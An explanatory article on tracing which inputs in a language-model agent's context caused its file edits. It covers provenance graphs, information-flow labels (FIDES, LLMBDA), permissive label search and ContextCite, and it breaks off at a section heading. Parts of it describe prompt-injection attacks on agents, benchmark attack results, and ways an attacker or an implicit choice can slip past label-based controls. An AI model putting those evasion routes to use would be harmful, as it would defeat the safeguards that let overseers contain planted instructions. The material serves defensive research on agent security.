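# Attributing a language-model agent's writes to the inputs in its context window

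## Why it is hard to say which input caused an agent's edit

A language-model agent uses a language model to work through a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and changing stored data. Attributing a change means identifying which of the things the agent read led to it. This is needed when an input turns out to be bad, such as an outdated configuration file or a web page containing planted instructions, and someone has to find the changes it led to. In ordinary software, a programmer can often do this by tracing a value through the code. An agent's changes come from calls to a model, and each call takes in everything the agent has read so far, so no code path links a particular input to a particular change.

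### The agent loop

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026), a paper on how agents shorten their histories, describes the model as a function from one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) to another. The input to one call is the context window, though some writers use that term for the maximum length and call the text itself the context. The model carries nothing over between calls, so the software around it resends the record each time. The record starts with the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and descriptions of the available tools. The user's request follows, and then whatever has happened since. The model answers with plain text or with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

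A write is an action that changes stored state, such as a file edit or a database update, and in this loop it is another tool request. The model produces the file's path and the new text token by token. The whole context window is available for each token, so a file the agent opened forty steps ago is as much a part of the input as one it opened a moment ago.

Sending an agent's full history at every call is costly, risks exceeding the model's limit, and adds noise from irrelevant material, according to *ContextRender* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing what to carry forward. Agent systems such as OpenClaw and OpenCode therefore trim or condense old material. This only partly narrows the list of possible causes of an edit. Deleting an old tool result prevents it from directly causing later edits, but the agent may already have written something based on it. If a model condensed the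 old results into a summary, the summary could depend on any of them.

In an invented run, the tax-rate example, an agent working on a billing program makes 30 reads and 10 edits, with one edit after every third read. In edit 7, it writes `TAX_RATE = 0.19` into billing.py. By then it has made 21 reads, including those of rates.yaml, a configuration file that contains the rate 0.19; a test log that contains the same number; and AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions for coding agents, which includes the rule that constants belong in billing.py. The agent has also noted the rate in its own text. Someone later finds that rates.yaml was wrong.

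### What a provenance graph can record

A provenance graph records, as nodes and edges, which data, activities and agents produced which other data. The most widely known vocabulary for such graphs is *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Its nodes are entities (such as a file in a particular state), activities that happen over a period of time, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. The relation `used` connects an activity to an entity it began to make use of, and `wasGeneratedBy` connects an entity to the activity that produced it. The relation `wasDerivedFrom` connects an entity to another that it was transformed, updated or constructed from. The loosest relation, `wasInfluencedBy`, covers all of these, but W3C recommends using the more specific relation instead.

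The agent's log shows that edit 7 used rates.yaml and that the new version of billing.py wasGeneratedBy edit 7. It would be more useful to know that billing.py wasDerivedFrom rates.yaml, but this claim, called a derivation edge when recorded, does not follow from the other two. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painter's activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting was not derived from that paint. W3C concludes that a chain of use and generation is necessary for derivation but not sufficient, and PROV-DM does not specify how to determine whether an input contributed to the output.

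Under the formal rules that accompany W3C's PROV standard, a program can infer use and generation from a derivation that names them and the activity involved, but it cannot infer a derivation from use and generation. Use and generation do imply `wasInfluencedBy`, but only between an entity and an activity. If edit 7 used rates.yaml and generated billing.py, a program can conclude that rates.yaml influenced edit 7 and that edit 7 influenced billing.py, but not that rates.yaml influenced billing.py. Derivation is also not transitive. If a graph records that the agent's note derives from rates.yaml and that billing.py derives from the note, the specification has no rule for concluding that billing.py derives from rates.yaml, so whoever searches the graph has to decide whether to follow the chain.

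### Dependency explosion, in programs and in model calls

Security investigators faced this problem long before language-model agents existed. They reconstruct attacks from operating-system logs, which record the files and network connections that each program read and wrote but not what happened inside it. Investigators usually assume that one write "depends on all read events that happen before it" in the same process, as the slides for *MPI* put it (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2017). For a program that stays open for days, that assumption ties each output to almost every input, and *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks across company networks, describes the resulting graphs as dense with false dependencies. Investigators call this dependency explosion. In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu describe a case in which a user clicked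 a link in a phishing email and the browser downloaded a malicious file. The user had visited 11 sites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes, and the graph contained 225 connections, any of which could have been the source of the file. Timing did not identify the source, because the connection closest to the file write was to Google. Lee, Zhang and Xu split each process into units, one for each pass through the program's event loop, because a pass usually handles a single message or request. This reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23.

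Splitting an agent's run into the passes of its loop does not rule out any of the inputs that might have caused an edit, because each pass receives the accumulated text of the earlier passes. The agent needs that text to remember its task. A browser also runs as a loop, but Lee and colleagues could separate its handling of one page from its handling of the next and then add back the few links through memory that joined them.

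The other remedy is to trace data inside the step. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) explains that a link from a system log is weak because it requires only that one event end where a later event begins, whether or not any data passed between them. Tracing inside the process fixes much of this, at an overhead the paper puts at two to ten times. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (2012) followed individual records through a car-sales workflow with 20,000 cars and 10,000 executions, and found that any one output depended on about 2% of the stored records and on two user inputs. If the provenance system had treated each step as a closed box, it would have recorded every sale as depending on all the records and all 10,000 inputs.

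A program can track which records each operation in a database query touched, but nobody yet has an equally dependable method for a model call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and elsewhere, describes separating the flows inside a model as an open research problem, because models mix all their inputs. For now, systems that pass labels such as "untrusted" from input to output have to assume that an output carries every label found on any input. The explosion therefore recurs, with outputs collecting labels from inputs that may not have affected them.

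The trace of an agent run records what went into each call and what came out. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) converted six collections of agent runs into graphs and found that no trace records what a step relied on. For one collection, a set of database tasks called tau-bench, Zhao linked each consequential write to every earlier database read and labelled the result an upper bound, because the trace did not show which read the write had used.

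If we ask the agent why it made an edit, its explanation also needs checking, because it is more output from the same process. The agent's note about the tax rate may name a source, and people do use such explanations, but a model can cite a passage that it did not use or act on something that it never mentions. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance for agents, classes an edge that rests on the agent's own report as "declared" and ranks it the weakest sort.

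### Counting the edges in the tax-rate example

Under the investigators' rule, every edit depends on every read before it. In the invented run, edit 1 comes after 3 reads, edit 2 after 6, and so on up to edit 10 after 30:

3 + 6 + 9 + … + 30 = 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165 edges.

The agent's earlier edits are also in the context window because its tool requests stay in the record. Linking each of the ten edits to all the edits before it adds 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 links, for a total of 210. The agent's notes and plans would add more.

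If every read is linked to every later edit, the number of edges rises roughly with the square of the run's length. A run of 30 reads and 10 edits, with three reads before each edit, has 165 edges from reads. A run twice as long with the same pattern has 630, nearly four times as many. These edges add no information, because anyone who knew the two totals and the pattern could list them all without opening a file. Zhao found in real data that when a graph assumes each step used every earlier step, its structure reflects only the size of the run.

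The rule links edit 7 to all 21 candidate reads in the log, but only rates.yaml, the test log and AGENTS.md influenced the edit. The other 18 links would send a reviewer to inputs that had no effect on it.

### Cause and support, content and control

Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused an output, while corroborative attribution identifies the sources that support its content, whether or not they helped produce it. The agent read rates.yaml and the test log, which both corroborate `TAX_RATE = 0.19` because they contain the number. We can't tell from their contents whether the model took the value from rates.yaml, the test log or the agent's own note. The agent also read AGENTS.md, which contains no tax rate, so it doesn't corroborate 0.19. But without AGENTS.md, the agent might have put the constant in a different file.

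Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. A tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. They also note that the two relations need different tests. One judges support by reading the contents of the source and the output, and cause by asking what would have happened otherwise, typically through ablation (removing or replacing a source and seeing whether the output changes) or by rerunning the agent. *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) had already applied this idea to databases, defining part of an output as dependent on part of an input if changing the input may change the output. The tax-rate example shows one way that testing for such dependence can go wrong. If rates.yaml is removed, the model may still write 0.19 because the test log is there.

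A second distinction, independent of the first, is between content influence and control influence. A source has content influence when its content reappears in the write, as the number in rates.yaml does. It has control influence when it causes the write or determines where or how it happens. AGENTS.md had control influence on edit 7 because it determined the location. The distinction affects the repair, because an error in rates.yaml means someone has to correct the number, while an error in AGENTS.md may mean only that someone has to move it.

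Other systems draw the line between control and data dependency differently. *AgentArmor* (2025), a defence against planted instructions, defines a control dependency as an input affecting which tool the agent calls, and a data dependency as an input affecting the call's parameters. A file path is a parameter, so the effect of AGENTS.md on edit 7 would count as a data dependency under this definition. Results from the two schemes are therefore not directly comparable.

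### What a missed edge and a false edge cost

Once rates.yaml turns out to be wrong, the owner of the billing program needs to know which edits to review or reverse. Li and colleagues call this search forward tracking, which means starting from one point and finding everything that causally depends on it. Under the rule that links each edit to all earlier reads, the search returns every edit made after the agent read rates.yaml. These are at least edits 7 to 10, and all ten if the file was among the first three reads. Edit 7 and any later edits that used the constant are certainly affected, but the others may have nothing to do with tax.

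If an edge is missed, the error stays in place and nothing points to it. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) argues that even a capable agent may not catch it. The paper treats stored items as versions that rest on earlier versions, and an item passes only if its own conclusion stands and everything it rests on passes too. Suppose two memory stores differ only in whether some distant ancestor has failed. If the records retrieved for a request contain nothing about that ancestor, the agent receives identical text in both cases and must decide the same way. A better model does not help, because it does not see the evidence either. The argument covers only decisions made before any tool call, so an agent that happened to reopen rates.yaml could still notice the problem, but the missing edge is what would have given it a reason to look.

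False edges waste reviewers' time. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) notes that graphs built from system logs can have more than a million edges, and cites a survey of technical managers who, given their workloads, wanted about 10 to 100. Those managers dealt with products for detecting attacks on computers, and people reviewing an agent's edits may tolerate more edges or fewer. The invented run has 165 edges after only 40 actions, which is already above that range. If a program automatically reverses edits based on the graph, a false edge can also make it undo a correct edit.

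The right balance between missed links and false ones depends on the use. Someone about to send out invoices would rather check ten edits than miss one, while someone running an automatic rollback might rather miss an edit than revert good ones. Linking every edit to every earlier read misses no links, including those to rates.yaml, as long as the log is complete. Any method that narrows the 21 candidates for edit 7 to a handful risks dropping the input that turns out to be wrong.

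## FIDES and permissive labels: from every input to the inputs needed

Passing labels such as "untrusted" from inputs to outputs is a technique from information-flow control, a branch of computer security. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model agents. The paper's system, FIDES, was developed at Microsoft to stop prompt injection, or attacks through planted instructions. Its labels record how far data can be trusted and who may see it. A label could also name the files the data came from, which would make it a list of candidate derivation edges.

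### The join rule

Costa and colleagues arrange labels in a lattice, an ordering from less to more restrictive in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The smallest useful lattice for trust has two labels, trusted and untrusted. Their join is untrusted, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. Labels can also be sets. If Ann and Bob may edit one document, and Bob and Cy another, text made from both could contain work by any of the three, so the join is the union of the two sets. For secrecy, the sets list permitted readers and the join is their intersection. If the same pairs were the readers, only Bob could read the combined text.

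Part of the agent's software, the planner, keeps the conversation history and sends it to the model. In the basic design the planner holds one label for the whole history and updates it with every new message. The model's response takes that label:

label(response) = label(message 1) ⊔ label(message 2) ⊔ … ⊔ label(message n),

where ⊔ stands for the join. The tool descriptions also go into the call, but they are trusted and public and add nothing. If the response is a tool call, the call and its arguments inherit the label. The software then checks the call against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything in the call is trusted. After the call, the software labels the tool's result, and any stored data the tool may have changed, with the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and the stored data the tool may have read.

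If the initial labels are correct, this rule is sound, meaning that it may include inputs that didn't matter but never omits one that did. The model computes its response only from the history and the tool descriptions, so a source outside both cannot have influenced that response.

If labels name files in the invented tax-rate run, edit 7's label lists all 21 sources, and the ten edits together get 165 links, the same as under the investigators' rule. The join rule also adds labels that this count leaves out. The stored billing.py carries the 21 names, and any later run that opens it inherits them. Read requests are model output too, so the result of the 21st read carries the 20 earlier names as well as its own. This makes some sense, because something in an earlier file could have sent the agent to the later one.

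*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this outcome label explosion and lists three possible solutions. One replaces all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. Another removes or alters inputs and measures the effect on the agent's actions. The third would extract a simplified algorithm from the model's internals and pass labels through it. FIDES instead reduces what the model reads.

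### Keeping data out of the planner's history

When a tool returns a result, FIDES checks the label of each part. If a part's label would raise the label of the history, the planner stores the value in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, so the history's label doesn't change. The model can use the name as an argument in a later tool call, and the planner swaps in the real value and its label just before the call runs.

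Suppose a user asks an agent to read the top three emails and send them to someone on Slack. In an ordinary agent, the model reads the emails and writes the message, so the whole call is untrusted. In FIDES, the model sees only the name `#read_emails_0` and passes it to `send_message`, and FIDES replaces the name with the emails. The message argument is untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are trusted. There is no need to estimate influence, because the substitution shows that the message came from the emails, and the model could not have reacted to contents it never saw. A log of use and generation lacks this evidence of derivation.

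A summary is harder, because some model has to read the text. The planner can call `query_llm`, which sends chosen variables to a separate model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, labelled with the join of the planner's current label and the labels of the variables in the query. The join rule still applies inside that call, but the call has few inputs and the program records which ones.

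Some tasks require the planner itself to learn something. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email asks for a meeting, the planner has to know whether one does. FIDES lets it ask the separate model for a yes-or-no answer and then open that answer. The labels can include a data type. Types are ranked by how much information they can hold, from a yes-or-no value, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes-or-no value in a consequential action, on the grounds that the untrusted emails can influence the action by only one bit.

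If the only labels were trusted and untrusted, FIDES would do little for the billing program's owner, because the repository's files would presumably all be trusted and the planner would hide none of them. If the labels were file names, the planner would hide every newly read file. The agent could then send rates.yaml alone to the separate model, ask for the tax rate, and pass the answer into edit 7 without reading it. The label on that answer would list rates.yaml and any files the planner had already opened. But the agent would have to choose rates.yaml by its name, without seeing its contents. To learn where constants belong, the planner would have to open AGENTS.md, and the label on every later call would then include AGENTS.md, even for edits that the rule about constants didn't affect. So the labels would separate content influence from control influence fairly well for edit 7, but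 would still overstate the control influence of any file the planner had opened.

### What the guarantee covers

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a property taken from earlier work. Roughly, for a fixed sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data cannot change what reaches public storage. The guarantee does not cover the choice of sequence, so an observer who sees which tools the agent called may learn something about the data that led it to call them. A stronger property would cover that choice, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would in effect forbid the agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

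Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, object to this gap and to the exception for small data types. When FIDES lets a yes-or-no value through, they argue, a reviewer looking at that run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak. They also show how a choice can escape labels, using CaMeL, a related defence in which a model writes its plan as program code. In essence, a variable starts as true and the program resets it to false only if a secret balance is low. When the balance is high, the reset never runs, so the variable keeps its public label even though its value reveals the secret. A provenance graph can miss choices in a similar way. If AGENTS.md stopped an agent from creating a new settings file, there is no write to label.

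Garby and colleagues propose a small programming language, LLMBDA, in which a program can clear a conversation or fork it, which means working on a temporary copy and then discarding it. One example primes a model to extract postcodes and then forks the conversation once for each of three addresses, so no address can affect the answer for another. A conversation's label is still the join over all its messages, but the programmer controls which messages it contains. They prove in Lean, a system for machine-checked mathematics, that the labels hold for every program in the language, including programs in which the model writes and runs code. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

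### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings covering an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With policies in force, no attack succeeded against any of the planners. AgentDojo's automatic checker did count three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that they were not real. The researchers had also labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use, so FIDES began with near-perfect labels, whereas someone deploying it in practice would have to guess some of them.

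In tests without attacks, the join rule reduced task completion. The ordinary planner completed 93.3% of Slack tasks without policies and 20.0% with them, because one untrusted message in the history was enough to block later actions. FIDES completed 47.6% with policies. Across the four settings, with policies enforced on both, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary planner's, and 16 points higher with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. Its rate was lower in travel, where the policies allowed most of the ordinary planner's actions anyway.

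Hiding data also lowers task completion. Without policies, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary planner's with GPT-4o, and 6.3 points lower with o1. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or failed to use `query_llm` where it would have helped. Both models are now old, and the improvement from one to the other suggests that a current model would lose less. A better model would not fix every failure, because FIDES blocks some tasks by design. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, but opening the file makes the history untrusted. Coding agents also follow instructions from a file when they read AGENTS.md.

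Costa and colleagues measured attacks stopped and tasks completed. They did not compare the labels on an action with the sources that had actually influenced it, so the experiment gives no error rate for the labels as provenance. The program's own record identifies the source of any value the planner passed along unread, but for anything the planner opened, the label is still an upper bound on the sources that influenced the action.

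### Finding a smaller set of inputs

FIDES limits which inputs the model receives before it acts. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, give the model every input first, then look for a smaller set that would have produced a comparable answer. The inputs are labeled documents, which can include the model's earlier output.

The system runs the model on all the documents and keeps the output. It then tries each less restrictive label and measures how likely the original output is given only the documents that label allows. If the likelihood does not drop much, the search continues to even less restrictive labels. Otherwise, the system abandons that branch. It then picks one of the labels that passed, runs the model again on the documents that label allows, and returns the new output with that label, discarding the original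 output.

Siddiqui and colleagues measure likelihood by perplexity, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. For an output of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A smaller set passes if it raises the perplexity of the original output by no more than a tolerance, λ. Suppose the output is one token, with probability 0.9 given all the documents. Its perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If a smaller set lowers the probability to 0.8, the perplexity becomes 1.25, a rise of 0.14, so the set passes at λ = 0.2. If it lowers the probability to 0.7, the rise is 0.32 and the set fails.

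Perplexity averages over the whole output, which is a problem for file edits. In a 40-token edit, a single token, a digit, might depend on one file. If removing that file cuts the digit's probability from nearly 1 to 0.01 and leaves the other tokens near 1, the perplexity rises only from 1 to about 1.12, so at λ = 0.2 the search would accept a set of inputs that lacks the source of the digit. Siddiqui and colleagues found that their results were very sensitive to λ and that the best value differed between datasets.

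The search considers only the sets of documents that correspond to a label. With two labels, trusted and untrusted, the only alternative to test is leaving out everything untrusted. If every document has its own label, the number of sets can double with each document, reaching about 2.1 million for 21 documents. Abandoning failed branches reduces the number tested, but the search is certain to find every minimal label only if adding a document never makes the output less predictable. Irrelevant documents sometimes distract models, so in practice the search is a heuristic.

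### The three versions and their scores

The main version puts the documents in the model's prompt, as retrieval systems usually do, and needs another model call to test each smaller set. An alternative uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which predicts the next token twice, once from its training without the documents and once by finding similar passages in the documents and seeing which tokens followed them. It then mixes the two predictions, in equal parts in this experiment. Leaving out a document changes only the second prediction, which takes little compute to redo, so the whole search needs one extra model call per query. As a baseline, Siddiqui and colleagues asked the model which documents had influenced it, a method they call introspection.

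The experiments used Llama-2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. One dataset had invented personal records spread over 128 documents. Each of its 64 questions came with 14 documents in the context, and the search had to find every minimal set of documents that contained the answer. Another dataset had 40 short conversations in which an assistant called a search tool, and in 20 of them the trusted results were enough for the answer. The table gives the share of record questions with exactly the right sets, and the share of those 20 conversations where the method correctly lowered the label.

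| Method | Records, 7B | Records, 70B | Conversations, 7B | Conversations, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in the prompt | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85% | 95% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 53.1% | 57.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Introspection | 1.6% | 12.7% | 45% | 80% |

The small model searched the records as well as the large one, so a cheap model might be able to run the search for an expensive one. Asking the model worked tolerably for judging whether the untrusted documents mattered at all, but almost never for naming the right combinations out of 16,384 possible sets. This matters for agents, which often explain their edits by naming a file. However, the score for asking the model depends on how the question is worded, and Siddiqui and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

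Real text was harder. The test used 240 trusted news articles paired with unreliable versions, and 3,465 generated questions, 647 of which allowed a less restrictive label. The prompt-based method found the right label for 57% of the 647 with the small model and 39% with the large one. In 23% of the cases where the small model lowered the label, it had dropped a necessary source. That figure assumes a search engine that always finds the relevant articles, and it rose to 30% with a realistic one.

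### Whether regeneration removes the excluded inputs

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that errors in the search cannot make the final label wrong. Even if the system chooses a bad set of documents, perhaps because an attacker misled it, the model then writes the new output from that set alone. The argument seems right for that one call, because the excluded text is absent from the input and the model carries nothing over from the earlier call.

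This makes it unusual among ways of narrowing the 21 candidates for edit 7. Its label is true because the system rewrote the edit to match, so a derivation edge recorded from the label is based on what the program did, not on an estimate. But the edge belongs to the new edit, not the original. In the tax-rate example, either AGENTS.md with rates.yaml or AGENTS.md with the test log could be enough for edit 7. The search can return both sets, and the application has to choose one. If it chooses the set with the test log, the new edit does not depend on rates.yaml in that call. Someone who later searches from the faulty rates.yaml would miss edit 7, even though billing.py would still contain the wrong rate.

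The excluded inputs can also affect which set the system chooses, because the search tries to match an output that the model wrote with everything in view. Suppose two files in another run give different rates, and a comment in a third file leads the model to prefer one of them. The search finds that the preferred file makes the chosen rate likely without the comment, so it drops the comment. The edit is then regenerated without the comment, even though the comment determined which rate went in. The choice of set can convey at most one bit about the excluded documents when there are two labels, but up to 21 bits when there are 21 separately labelled sources. This may be tolerable for security, since an attacker can only steer the agent among outputs that the permitted documents would produce anyway. But someone tracing a wrong value would need to fix the comment, and no edge leads to it.

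The new write may differ from the old one. In the conversation dataset, Siddiqui and colleagues scored both outputs from 0 to 1 on how much wording they shared with a reference answer. The regenerated text scored almost the same as the original where a less restrictive label was possible, but where it was not, the score fell by 0.34 for the small model and 0.31 for the large one. Shared wording is a weak test for code, because two edits that differ in one digit have nearly all their wording in common. An agent would also have to regenerate the write before it acts. If edit 7 is already in billing.py, its owner can use the search to look for plausible sources, but the guarantee applies only to a regenerated edit that replaces the old one.

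Earlier text from the agent is the hardest case. The agent noted the tax rate in its own words, so a set that leaves out rates.yaml but keeps the note still contains the number. Siddiqui and colleagues provide for this in principle by treating earlier model output as a labelled document. But if the agent wrote the note with the full history in view, the join rule labels it with every source read up to that point, and the search can keep the note only by accepting all of those sources. Edit 7 could get a narrow label only if the system had also regenerated the note from a small set.

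The same problem affects reads. Under FIDES's rule, the result of each read inherits the labels of everything that came before the request. The labels on the 21 results would then grow one source at a time. The search could form only the first read, the first two reads, and so on, so rates.yaml would always come with everything read before it. A designer can avoid this by regenerating every read request from a small set, which requires a search at each step of the run, or by labelling contents by file alone and ignoring why the agent opened each file. Siddiqui and colleagues label documents by source. That suits their test conversations, where one search leads to one answer, but a long run contains many opportunities for one file to lead the agent to another.

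### Labels on sessions and labels on items

Any system that stores text for an agent to use later has to choose how finely to label it. In *AgentKernel*, a design for an operating system for agents, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to label agent memory. In session-level labelling, everything stored during a session gets the most restrictive combination of labels found in it. In their example, a session contains a user's preference, a secret email and an untrusted web excerpt, so the system would mark even the harmless preference as both secret and untrusted. They call this sound but unusable. In the tax-rate run, a session-level rule with file names as labels would link each of the ten edits to all 30 reads, making 300 links instead of 165.

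Zou and colleagues prefer to label each memory item separately. Their procedure splits the session into segments by source, determines which segments support an item, and then searches for the least restrictive labels under which the item remains valid, within a tolerance λ. The search closely resembles the one Siddiqui and colleagues use, but the description doesn't include having a model rewrite the item from the chosen segments, so the procedure lacks the guarantee that regeneration provides. The label's accuracy therefore depends on correctly judging which segments support the item. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could escape the label by writing text that blurs the boundaries between segments. They present the procedure as a design argument and do not report an error rate.

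The procedure also tests whether inputs support a write, not whether they caused it. For the agent's note about the tax rate, it would return rates.yaml and the test log as alternatives, regardless of which one the agent used. It would leave out AGENTS.md, and that omission is probably correct for the note. For edit 7, though, the procedure would miss the reason the constant is in billing.py.

Zou and colleagues accept the risk of missing labels because a separate layer limits which files and network addresses each tool can reach. That layer may contain an attack that slips past the labels, but it does not help someone with a faulty rates.yaml find the edits that used it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves open how much text each label should cover, and suggests practical boundaries such as whole messages or, for a web agent, the site each piece of text came from. For a coding agent,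 the natural equivalent is the file. Labels on whole files would separate rates.yaml from AGENTS.md, but if an agent's edit used only one line of a long configuration file, correcting any other line would still flag the edit for review.

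## ContextCite: scoring inputs by removing them at random

The search by Siddiqui and colleagues accepts or rejects whole sets of documents, depending on how likely the original output remains without the others, but it doesn't score individual documents. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar measurement to score each input. The paper introduced the term "context attribution" for this task. Given a context, a query and the model's response, a context attribution method assigns each source a score that should reflect how much it contributed to the response. The paper mostly uses single sentences as sources, but a source can be any part of the context, including a whole file.

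In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B was asked about the weather in Antarctica in January and given an encyclopedia article of 98 sentences. It answered that January temperatures range from −26 °C to −3 °C at McMurdo Station and are around 15 °C on the Antarctic Peninsula. The two sentences with those temperatures scored 58.1 and 33.9, and a sentence about low precipitation scored 3.06. The McMurdo sentence gives −26 °C as the average for August and −3 °C for January, so the model had misread it. Nothing in the article supports the range it gave, but the score still identifies the sentence that led to the mistake, which makes this an example of contributive attribution.

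### How ContextCite computes a score

Suppose the context C has d sources, Q is the query, and R is the response the model has already written. An ablation vector v has one entry per source, 1 if the source stays and 0 if it goes. ContextCite relies on the function

f(v) = p(R | ABLATE(C, v), Q),

the probability that the model would write exactly R from the query and the remaining sources. The model doesn't write anything new at this stage. The software gives it the shortened context followed by R, reads off the probability of each token of R, and multiplies them. For edit 7 in the invented tax-rate run, v has 21 entries, one for each read.

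Trying every possible v would take about 2.1 million passes through the model, so ContextCite samples a few at random. In each sample, every source has an even chance of staying, independently of the others. ContextCite computes f(v) and converts it to the logit scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.95 has a logit of 2.94, and 0.05 has a logit of −2.94. Probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1, which a sum of separate contributions might not do, but logits have no limits. ContextCite then looks for the weights that make this formula fit the samples best:

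logit f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the formula a surrogate model because they use it in place of the language model to predict the effect of removing sources. The weight wᵢ, which is the score of source i, estimates how much the logit rises when source i is present, averaged over contexts that each contain about half of the other sources, chosen at random.

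In the Antarctica example, the formula had 99 unknown numbers, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues used only 32 ablations, so infinitely many choices of weights would fit. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d|. The penalty sets the weights of sources that contribute little to exactly zero. By a known result about LASSO, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sources.

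This works only if few sources matter. To check, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time and counted those whose removal changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. For 95% of statements, the count was at most 11 in news summaries and at most 6 in answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. The count probably misses repeated facts, because if two sentences contain the same fact, removing only one may barely change the statement's probability.

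The size of a weight also depends on the text. A long response has a tiny total probability, so its logit is almost equal to the logarithm of that probability. A weight of 58.1 then means that the sentence made the exact response about 10²⁵ times more likely. For a short and predictable text, such as a line of code, the logit magnifies differences between probabilities close to 1. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds as much to a score (about 4.6) as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99. This makes scores from different edits hard to compare, so it is difficult to set one threshold for recording an edge.

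### Grading the scores

No dataset records which sentences a model really used, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues grade the scores by removing more sources. Their simpler metric, the top-k log-probability drop, removes the k sources with the highest scores:

top-k drop = ln p(R | C, Q) − ln p(R | C without the top k sources, Q).

A larger drop means that the method found sources the response depended on more. The other metric, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), covers all the sources. It takes random ablation vectors v₁ to v_m and, for each one, adds up the scores of the sources that stay. Writing τ for the list of scores and τ·v for that sum,

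LDS = ρ( f(v₁), …, f(v_m) ; τ·v₁, …, τ·v_m ),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the sums put the ablations in the same order as the real probabilities do, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

Both metrics evaluate scores by the effects of removing sources, and LDS measures almost exactly what ContextCite fits its weights to predict. The comparison therefore favours ContextCite over methods that don't use ablations. A high LDS is useful because it means the scores predict the effects of removing sources, but it isn't independent evidence of what the model read.

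Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the methods on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about a whole Wikipedia article, Hotpot QA has questions that need facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarise. Llama-3-8B and a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, wrote the responses. The researchers attributed each sentence of a response separately. ContextCite used 32, 64, 128 or 256 ablations. They compared it with leave-one-out, which removes one source at a time and scores it by the drop in log-probability, and with methods based on attention (the model's internal weights for how much each token draws on earlier ones), gradients (how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in the input), and similarity of meaning.

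With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat every competitor on both metrics. It couldn't have beaten leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out tries each single removal and picks the most damaging one. But leave-one-out needs one pass per source plus one for the full context, according to *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on reducing the method's compute. A TyDi QA article averages 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needs about 167 passes, against 32 for ContextCite.

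Attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. It takes far less compute than repeated ablation, but anyone using it to trace edits would have to test it again for each new model. ContextCite's advantage held for Mistral-7B and, in a smaller test, for Llama-3-70B.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to find injected instructions, and report that it ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. This figure seems to combine sets of attacks with quite different results. On Llama-3-8B, ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of the 91 cases where the attack had worked. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 attacks that an algorithm had optimised. In one of the misses, the injected text told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player, and the model added the reference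 but otherwise wrote much the same answer. In another, the model refused to summarise an article, and ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model refused even without the attack, so this ranking was arguably right.

A planted instruction is a favourable case for ContextCite because it usually appears once and changes the whole response. A wrong value in a configuration file can be harder to trace, since it may change only a single number and other files may repeat it.

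### When two files contain the same number

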